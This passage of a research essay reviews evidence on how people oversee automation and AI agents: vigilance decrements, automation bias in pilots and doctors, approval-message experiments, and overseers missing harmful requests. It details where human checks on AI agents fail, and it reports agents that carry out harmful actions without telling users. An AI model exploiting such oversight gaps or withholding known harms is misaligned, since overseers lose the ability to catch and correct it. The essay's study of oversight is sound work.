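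About half of the thirty or so studies from the 1970s that applied signal detection theory to watchkeeping came from industrial settings. The psychologist John Swets reviewed the studies at the time and found that people's thresholds for reporting a signal consistently became stricter as a watch went on, while a loss of sensitivity was not very likely. In a more recent test, participants watched for hazards that the automation could not detect during a 40-minute drive in an automated vehicle, without having to steer or brake. According to the trade publication Electronics360, their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent, and most failed to notice vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions.

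How well these experiments apply to AI oversight probably depends on the kind of off-switch. Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people do not get worse over a watch at detecting signals that stay in view. If that is right, the clock experiments apply better to an employee who watches a moving log with a stop button than to one who answers messages that wait. The rarity experiments apply to both. Parasuraman's experiments also apply to both, at least when the employee has other work to do, although his participants had only ten seconds to react and a person answering an approval request may have all day.

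### Do higher stakes make people careful?

In the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for their noisily rational overseer, errors become rarer as the stakes rise. Signal detection theory gives this idea some support. In the calculation above, where one request in a hundred was harmful, the best threshold let through 90 per cent of the harmful requests. If a wrong approval is 40 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the best threshold lets through only 29 per cent of them, but it also refuses 7 per cent of harmless requests. Higher stakes should therefore largely offset the effect of rarity, if people respond to them as the theory recommends.

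*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* varied how often targets appeared and how much people earned for finding them. Paying more for rare targets than for common ones made people faster and more accurate at finding the rare ones. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence. The stakes in such an experiment are small sums or points, so it cannot show how fear of a disaster would affect performance.

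Lives can depend on the work of radiologists and baggage screeners, yet *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. Rarity is only one possible cause, since some tumours are hard to see and some weapons are well hidden. But these figures show that serious consequences are not enough to make misses negligible.

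Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and adding a second searcher, but only one worked. They interspersed the ordinary work with bursts of pictures in which targets were common and participants were told whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms.

### How the errors differ from random noise

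A noisily rational overseer can miss many disasters only if the noise parameter β is so high that they also refuse many good actions. Missing 40 per cent of actions worth −40, in line with the laboratory figure for rare targets, would mean refusing 47 per cent of actions worth +10. But people in these experiments typically raise so few false alarms that researchers struggle to measure them. No value of β can describe a person who misses more than half of the harmful actions, because the formula always makes approving a harmful action less likely than refusing it.

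A small change brings the formula much closer to the evidence. The person can respond to what the action seems to be worth instead of what it is worth. For an employee who approves or refuses without opening the folder, every request seems to be worth the average of all requests. With the earlier values (+10 for deleting junk, −40 for deleting the contracts) and β = 2, the results are:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Average value of a request | Chance that an unread harmful request gets approval |
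|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 5 | 92% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 99% |

The miss rate now rises as the agent improves. It also rises during the day if the employee gradually reads fewer requests. When 1 per cent of requests are harmful, an employee who reads nine in ten and judges those correctly misses about 10 per cent of the harmful ones, and one who reads three in ten misses about 69 per cent.

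Higher stakes prevent far fewer harmful approvals than in the original formula, under which an action worth −400 would almost never be approved. If losing the contracts is worth −400 instead of −40, and one request in a hundred is harmful, the average request is still worth 5.9, and the employee who does not read approves 95 per cent of the harmful ones. At a loss of 4,000 the average becomes negative, and that employee refuses nearly everything, including the junk.

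## Experiments on over-trust and losing track of the machine

Reading every request would not by itself make the employee a reliable overseer. The employee could follow the agent's recommendation despite seeing the evidence against a deletion, misunderstand what the agent is doing, or work out the truth too late. Psychologists have studied each of these failures, mostly with pilots or with students on simple flight simulators.

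### Trusting the advice over the instruments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. The experiment compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

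Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and press other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. The markers and gauges produced 100 events. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the map and gauges were always right.

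The aid failed 12 times. In six cases it did not report a real event, and students who then missed the event made an error of omission. In the other six it made a recommendation that the map or gauges contradicted, and students who followed it made an error of commission.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and 23 per cent of these students followed all six. The correct information was on the same screen, so they failed because of poor judgment, not lack of information.

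The participants with the aid did not overestimate it either. They guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. The group with the aid also did not seem to be using the saved attention elsewhere, since they followed the target no better than the other group and found the experiment just as difficult.

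Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. But the aided students did better overall, as the average number of correct responses shows:

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

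The second row is calculated by subtraction from the totals Skitka reports. The aid added 11.2 correct responses in the first row and removed 6.2 in the second, so it does more harm than good if an error of the second kind is more than about 1.8 times as bad as one of the first. In the folder example, losing the contracts does four times as much harm as deleting junk does good.

The students added little as overseers. The aid alone would have been right on 88 events, and the students supervising it were right on 88.7. They corrected 5.6 of its 12 faults but responded wrongly to 5 of its 88 correct announcements. Some of those five errors may have come from ignoring good advice, the opposite of over-trust.

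These results give a miss rate of 53 per cent and, loosely speaking, a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent. In the earlier calculation, 5 per cent of an agent's proposals were harmful and each harmful one lost 40. With an overseer who made errors at the students' rates, that agent's work would be worth about −0.16 per request. That is better than the −1.05 from letting it act alone, but worse than switching it off. The stakes in that calculation were invented, and the overseers were students working for course credit rather than employees protecting contracts, so the result shows only that miss rates high enough to cancel the benefit of an off-switch do occur.

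### Telling people to check

In a second experiment in the same report, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some students were told they could check the aid's recommendations, and others were told they had to. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

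On average, the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong recommendations. The prompt, the order to verify and the second person made no significant difference to either number. Students who had the lesson about the two errors followed 2.59 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

The result for pairs is the most surprising, because a pair would have missed only about 10 per cent of the events if each member had missed 31 per cent independently. However, the second person also had to solve multiplication problems, which imitated a co-pilot's other duties, and only the first could press the buttons. With 96 crews across 12 combinations of conditions, the experiment could also have failed to detect a modest benefit from the second person. Still, a company that adds a second approver should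 not assume that the two approvers' errors will be independent, especially when both see the same recommendation.

### Do professionals do better?

Mosier, Skitka and Heers repeated the test with professional pilots in simulated flights. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so these pilots may have felt accountable because they were careful, rather than the other way round. When explaining their decisions, pilots were also likely to remember seeing evidence that had not been there. An employee's honest account of why a deletion looked safe may therefore be a poor record of what they checked.

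Among doctors, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating for each. They believed that a newly developed AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

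| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The difference between the columns overstates the harm from misleading suggestions because it also includes any help from correct ones.

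Wrong advice does not always have such a strong effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying Dratsch's figures to practice, and *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a much lower figure from a study of heart recordings in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent the patient received unnecessary drugs.

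The broadest survey of the evidence is *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review that covers several fields but concentrates on healthcare. It reports that decision aids improve overall performance in most studies, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors the aids can introduce. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) adds that relatively little is known about how inaccurate advice affects clinicians. Evidence about experience is mixed. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which draws on the systematic review, people rely less on technology as they gain confidence in their own decisions, but familiarity with the technology can also make them doubt their instincts and accept its errors.

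Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a fault in the user, and so encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes of these errors. The objection fits Skitka's results well, since most of the instructions to be careful had little effect. It is also a reason to look at how the machine presents its advice before blaming the employee who followed it.

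### Following a robot during a fire alarm

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues staged an apparent emergency to test whether high stakes make people more sceptical of a robot. Participants first worked with a guide robot on an ordinary task and saw how it behaved. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. People followed the robot's directions even when it had malfunctioned earlier.

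According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers could stop people from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some participants followed it the wrong way, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers offered several innocent explanations. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. They were also university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. These are good reasons not to predict behaviour in real fires from the study. But politeness and a sense of obligation could still undermine an off-switch, because an employee who approves a harmful request for either reason still lets the action through.

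If earlier mistakes count for little and only a mistake in the present emergency changes people's minds, the employee may keep trusting an agent that has already deleted the wrong folder once. By contrast, in the models that let a robot or a person learn over many rounds, later decisions depend on past outcomes.

### A machine that changes mode by itself

An overseer also needs to know what the machine is doing, and pilots of modern airliners often don't know this. The main evidence is in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a study of the flight-management system, a computer that steers an airliner along a route the pilots have entered. The system has many modes, each with its own rules for controlling speed, height and direction.

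They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline who flew the Boeing 737-300, and 135 replied. Two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 79 per cent agreed that it still surprised them. The low response rate may have inflated these figures, since pilots who had trouble with the system had more reason to reply.

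The pilots also described particular incidents, 28 of which involved mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, a pilot had set a fixed rate of climb or descent that was too steep for the aircraft to hold its speed. The system then switched to another mode to protect the aircraft, and the rate changed dramatically.

Sarter and Woods explain how an operator can be wrong about which mode a system is in. Early automated systems changed mode only on command, so an operator who remembered the last command knew the current mode. The flight-management system can also change mode when it reaches a target or a safety limit, so the pilot has to notice the change on a display. But pilots do not watch the mode displays all the time. They look when they expect a change, and if they don't understand when the system will change mode, they don't know when to look.

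A pilot who misses a mode change keeps interpreting the aircraft's behaviour by the rules of the old mode. Other displays may not reveal the mistake. On one aircraft, pilots enter either a rate or an angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. An error can also take a long time to have visible effects, since the system can fly long stretches without further instructions. Pilots then get little feedback about how the modes really work, so they keep the misunderstanding that caused the error.

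The company's agent could mislead the employee in the same way if it normally listed files for deletion but deleted them by itself once the disk was 95 per cent full.

### Twenty pilots between Los Angeles and San Francisco

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots on a one-hour simulated flight. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training for the 737-300. The flight included ordinary tasks, such as changing the route, and events chosen to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

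Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with the ordinary tasks, but the unusual events were much harder. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort it at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull the throttles back and brake. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle system pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Three of the 16 remembered this when the researchers asked directly. Four pilots disconnected the system at once, but one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure.

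This case matters for off-switches because the pilots knew from the question that the take-off had to stop. They only had to say how they would stop it, and the plan that 16 of them gave would have failed because they did not know, or did not remember, how the machine would treat their command. Under Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, the designer decides what counts as a request for shutdown, so a designer who accepts only the disconnect switch could call the aircraft obedient while a pilot was pulling hard on the throttles.

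During the approach to San Francisco, the researchers also switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The relevant markings disappeared from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes (not precisely timed) to notice, although they were looking straight at it. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* makes the general point that looking at an indicator does not guarantee awareness or understanding of it. A log of which messages an employee opened would therefore be weak evidence of what the employee took in.

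Eight of the 20 pilots also selected the automatic approach mode without first lowering the target altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not begin to descend. Seven could not name any way to leave that mode after the aircraft had locked on to the landing signals. A pilot might have to do this quickly to avoid another aircraft.

These results are relevant to the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, where the optimal plans require the person to know the AI's strategy. Trained pilots with manuals, including a group that averaged a thousand hours of practice, often did not know how a system that follows fixed rules would behave. An AI agent whose behaviour nobody has written down as rules would probably be harder to predict.

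The simulator results do not show how often pilots make such errors on real flights, because Sarter and Woods chose the events to cause trouble, asked some questions about hypothetical situations, and had one pilot do most of the work that two would normally share. Experience also helped pilots avoid some errors. Five of the six trainees at some point entered a new target and forgot to select a mode that would act on it, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did. The equipment is more than thirty years old, but Barshi, in an article that cites work from as late as 2024, writes that the aviation industry still struggles with pilots' role as supervisors.

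### Being out of the loop

The overseer must also act in time. Human-factors researchers call operators "out of the loop" when automation has done a task for so long that they are slow or clumsy at taking it over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that gives rule-based advice, did part of the work. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness, meaning poor knowledge of what was happening and what was likely to happen next.

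Several things could cause this loss of awareness, including complacency, poorer feedback from the automated system, and a shift from active work to passive watching. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive watching was the most likely cause in their experiment. People with more control over the task lost less awareness. This supports Bainbridge's claim that operators learn about a process by acting on it. It is also a reason to expect an employee to learn less about the server by approving an agent's finished plans than by choosing between plans.

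The effect of automation depends on which part of the job the machine takes over. Most tasks involve monitoring, working out the options, choosing one and carrying it out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested 30 people on many ways of sharing these steps with a computer, and found that they recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the task for them.

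The most systematic evidence is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranks systems by degree of automation, which is higher if the machine takes over later steps of a task, such as choosing and acting, or does more of any one step. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had less work to do, but they knew less about the situation and coped worse when the automation failed.

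A company that gives its agent more freedom will usually get better results when nothing goes wrong, but the employee will become worse at dealing with the agent's mistakes. Failures are rare, so ordinary results are a poor guide to how well the employee would handle one. Researchers used to hope that a medium degree of automation would provide most of the benefit and avoid most of the loss, but *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the earlier evidence as sparse and somewhat mixed.

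One experiment does favour leaving the last decision to a person, as a deferring agent does. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), participants flew a simulated aircraft and attacked targets by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the participant decided whether to release the weapon. Participants responded faster on a separate monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. The result is encouraging for approval messages, but it concerns how alert people stayed, not whether they refused the wrong targets.

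Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their 18 studies by reasonable criteria, but they doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces such as power plants. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. If they are right, the loss on a real server could be much larger or smaller than in the laboratory.

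### Handing control back to a driver

The problem is most urgent for drivers of automated cars. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and must notice when something goes wrong. With conditional automation, the next level up, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals. Researchers who study these handovers distinguish optional ones, which the driver can skip without harm, from mandatory ones, where a driver who does not respond will crash or nearly crash.

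Takeover time is the time from the car's request, or from the event that requires action, until the driver is back in control. The measured time depends on what researchers count as being back in control, because a driver can grip the wheel before working out which lane is free. At 108 kilometres an hour a car covers 30 metres a second, so a driver who needs five seconds to do both travels 150 metres in that time. Unless the system can warn that far ahead, even an attentive and sensible driver will be too late.

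Studies disagree about how partial automation affects drivers who are supposed to keep watching, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to carry out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, and others found that the workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

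An employee with only a stop button is in the same position as the driver of a partially automated car, and the faster the agent acts, the less time the employee has to intervene. If the agent deletes 20 folders a second and the employee needs five seconds to understand the log and press stop, the agent will delete 100 folders before it is stopped.

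## Experiments with people supervising today's AI systems

In the older experiments, the correct answer was usually on the screen, on a gauge or map. People who review an AI agent's work often have no such display and must work out what might be wrong. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how well programmers, doctors and ordinary computer users do this.

### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then gave 36 people who knew Python six short tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code.

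The agent wrote directly into the participant's file. In a third of the tasks its code was correct. In another third it had a blatant defect that failed the automatic checks and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the rest it had a silent defect that passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

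In one task the agent had to turn a customer's charges into a running total, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero and the code would return the full charge.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, so about 61 per cent remained. They fixed 8 per cent in one task and 75 per cent in the refund task, the lowest and highest shares, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

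Few of these misses came from not looking at all, since participants relied on the automatic checks alone in only six of the 71 cases. In 23 cases they ran a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not see what it meant. An employee on the company's server could fail in the same way by opening a folder, confirming that the files are old, and never checking whether other copies exist.

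In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This does not show that taking longer would have helped, because participants who found a defect also had to fix it.

The agent's autonomy stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the results show how scrutiny changes with repetition and visible errors, but not what happens as agents gain autonomy. After the first three tasks, the researchers told participants how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They made extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better. Practice may explain part of the gain. Suspicion may too, since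 one participant said the results suggested "a trap in the questions".

A visible failure had a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, a single good result is enough to restore trust. That would fit the evacuation experiment, in which people followed a robot that had malfunctioned earlier.

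### Doctors with wrong advice

Doctors who consult a language model also have to judge a plausible answer with no gauge to check it against. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial of doctors using ChatGPT-4o to help with diagnoses, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported the results. The trial compared doctors who saw some erroneous recommendations with doctors who saw error-free ones. All the doctors had training in the use of AI and could choose whether to consult the model.

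According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the doctors with error-free advice reached 84.9 per cent accuracy, and those exposed to errors scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the diagnosis that doctors ranked first. Both groups had the model, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, though the newsletter treats it as the harm from exposure to AI. The newsletter also treats the gap as evidence that training does not protect doctors, but every doctor had the training, so the trial cannot show how they would have done without it.

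To tell whether incorrect AI advice harms people's decisions or just fails to help, researchers need to compare those decisions with ones made without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals that did this, although the AI may not have been a language model. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the level people reached without advice.

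Some of this is ordinary trust in advice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors given inaccurate advice on chest X-rays did roughly 40 per cent worse than doctors given accurate advice, whether the researchers said the advice came from an AI or a human colleague.

Doctors also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The students Skitka tested also sometimes responded wrongly when the aid was right.

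### Approving an agent's requests

The employee in the server example has a narrower job than a doctor, because the agent proposes one action and the employee approves or rejects it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them harmful.

In their main example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. Only the agent's earlier steps show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

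Four groups of 20 people saw different versions of the approval message. The last column of the table shows the result of putting their error rates into the earlier calculation, in which 5 per cent of requests were harmful, each harmful action lost 40 and each good one gained 1.

| What the message showed | Harmful requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time | Value per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
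| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | −0.23 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s | −0.01 |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | +0.18 |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s | +0.33 |

With the plainest message, relying on approvals would do more harm than switching the agent off, but less than letting it act alone. The company's agent sends something close to that message, with a folder name and a one-line reason.

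Part of the problem was therefore missing information, which reviewers could not make up for by being careful. But people who had all the facts in a log, and typically took more than half a minute over each request, still approved a third of the harmful ones. Rearranging the facts seemed to help further, but the gain is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

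An agent that knew these error rates would have no reason to bypass the overseer. In the variant of the calculation where a harmful action loses 10, so that acting alone is worthwhile, the agent's incentive to keep asking ranges from 0.15 with the plainest message to 0.24 with the best one. Harmful requests would still get through even though the agent kept asking.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who do not work in software, the kind of user that consumer agents now target. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action allowed 40 per cent of the actions that overreached and refused 6 per cent of the actions that the tasks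 required.

Participants approved calling the airport to confirm a flight 88 per cent of the time, but permanently deleting an old timesheet only 35 per cent of the time and posting publicly that the user was travelling only 21 per cent. This gives some support to the model of a noisily rational overseer, who errs less when more is at stake. But Yan's messages named the data, recipient or amount involved. In the invoice example, the stakes depended on the agent's earlier steps, so people who saw only a short description could not take them into account.

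An action that nobody requested is not always harmful, and some participants may have been glad of the call to the airport. Yan's data allow a stricter test. A group of 35 participants set their own rules before the task. Later, 56 requests were for things these participants had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of them.

The rules did not make that group better overseers. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action outside its task, they approved it 67 per cent of the time. Yan cannot say why the rate was so much higher than 40 per cent, because the group saw only the requests their own rules sent them. Their ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably from those of people who had to approve everything.

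### When checking is not the main task

Hossain's and Yan's participants knew that their job was to judge each request, but people who use an agent to get something done are thinking about other things. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with the help of agents that an attacker had compromised. Afterwards they asked the participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual.

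With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent of participants said yes or were unsure. The share rose to 20 per cent with a reminder beside every answer, and to 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Before the tasks, about 75 per cent felt confident they could spot problems with AI.

Attention probably explains part of the contrast with Hossain's reviewers, who refused 45 per cent of harmful requests even with the plainest message. Parasuraman's participants also caught failures well when they had only the computer to supervise and badly when they had other work. But the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, since refusing a request is different from later recalling something odd.

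Expertise helped in some of these studies and not in others. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of automation bias in breast imaging, also reports that more training markedly protected against the bias, but this finding is based on only 20 residents. In the study by Li and colleagues, 6.8 per cent of people with technical expertise noticed something odd, against 9.6 per cent of the others. Expertise may help people judge the work itself but do much less to make them suspect that somebody has tampered with the agent.

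### Whether the older findings carry over

Automation bias carries over to today's AI systems, since programmers, doctors and ordinary users accepted faulty work or advice when they could have caught the errors. Trust also returned quickly after one correct task, which looks like complacency, although the evidence for it is thin.

The new experiments provide little evidence about how attention falls over long periods of supervision. Yan's sessions took about 11 minutes and Hossain's about 20, Dissanayake's participants did only six tasks, and no participant in these studies approved as many as 200 requests.

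Errors were also common in these experiments. Half of Hossain's requests were harmful, seven of Yan's 18 actions were out of scope, and a third of the programming tasks had a silent defect. In the older experiments on visual search, people missed far more targets when targets became uncommon. If the same holds for approvals, people would miss a larger share of errors from an agent that seldom errs than the 24 to 61 per cent they missed in these three experiments. Real consequences could lower the miss rates, however. One programmer told the researchers that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth as much effort.

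### What is different about language models

Many people worry that language models' fluent explanations make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the studies it found tested this directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* comes closer by comparing formats of explanation given to doctors in radiology, but those doctors were making diagnoses rather than deciding whether to approve an agent's request. Hossain and colleagues built their approval messages from recorded events instead of the agent's account of what it had done, and Yan's messages described each action without recommending approval. Neither experiment can therefore show how many more approvals an agent might win by arguing for its own request.

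Open-ended output is the feature these experiments test best. A gauge has a normal range, but the programmers had to decide for themselves which requirement the code might break, and in 23 cases they made only generic checks. The code was still either right or wrong, whereas Mitchell and colleagues point out that much of what a language model writes has no single correct answer to check it against, so reviewing a long report or a plan could be harder.

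Mitchell and colleagues also stress speed, because agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. None of the programming or approval experiments varied the agent's speed. In the copilot study, a model made suggestions during simulated consultations, while the doctor was still gathering information, and the study reports a sign of over-reliance. But those consultations moved at the pace of a conversation, which is slower than the agents Mitchell and colleagues describe.

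An agent, unlike a gauge, could also tell the user that something is wrong. In the experiments, people's reactions to warnings varied. Participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed in front of them, but three-quarters of Li's participants reported nothing odd even when alerts interrupted them. The researchers arranged the warnings in both cases, so the agent did not have to decide to give one.

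Experiments on AI models suggest that they often would not tell the user when a task turns out to be harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each task, the agent could learn that the action would harm someone only from a page it opened along the way. In three sets of runs, the agents carried out the harmful action without telling the user in 77, 50 and 15 per cent of cases. They carried it out and told the user in fewer than 2 per cent. The agents refused when someone stated the same harm outright.

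Shin asked four language models for a detailed work-up of a lung nodule in 64 written cases that also contained a life-threatening finding. The models mentioned that finding in 8 to 53 per cent of cases, and in nearly all cases when Shin asked for every significant finding. Results varied widely across a larger set of seven models, and one flagship model kept reporting the life-threatening finding, so newer systems may do better. But the models often did not volunteer such facts, as a corrigible agent would have to do to make up for an inattentive overseer.

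### How near this comes to the off-switch

Hossain's and Yan's experiments gave the overseer the easiest kind of off-switch, a request that stays pending until the person answers it. The programmers saw the agent's code only when it was finished, and the doctors received a recommendation that had no effect until they acted on it.

None of these experiments asked a person to stop an agent that was already running. A test of this would need an agent working at its normal speed, a harmful step somewhere in a long run of good ones, and a measure of the damage done by the time the person pressed stop. Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence on how well people would use a stop button comes from studies of pilots, drivers and students on flight simulators.

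Li's experiment is relevant to one part of the problem, because a person with a stop button also has to notice trouble when no request draws attention to it. The participants had no instruction to watch for trouble, so a dedicated overseer should do better than 8.6 per cent. But that figure counts everyone who later reported a doubt, including people who were only unsure, and some of them might not have pressed a button in time.

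## Records of how people oversee systems in use

The experiments on approval messages could count misses because the researchers knew which requests were harmful. Records from ordinary work cover far more decisions, made by people whose own projects or patients could be affected, but these records rarely show which decisions were wrong.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate can mean

In its original default setting, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, much as the file-deleting agent asks the employee. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent.

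Anthropic takes such a high rate to suggest that many users click through by reflex. They may, but the rate alone cannot show it. If a share h of requests is harmful, and the overseer has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the share of requests approved is

(1 − h)(1 − f) + h · m

Three very different situations give the same answer:

| Situation | h | m | f | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect overseer refuses every harmful request and no others | 3% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
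| An overseer reads nothing and refuses three in a hundred at random | 3% | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| The agent never proposes harm, and every refusal is a mistake or a matter of taste | 0% | – | 3% | 97% |

To test whether people catch harmful requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

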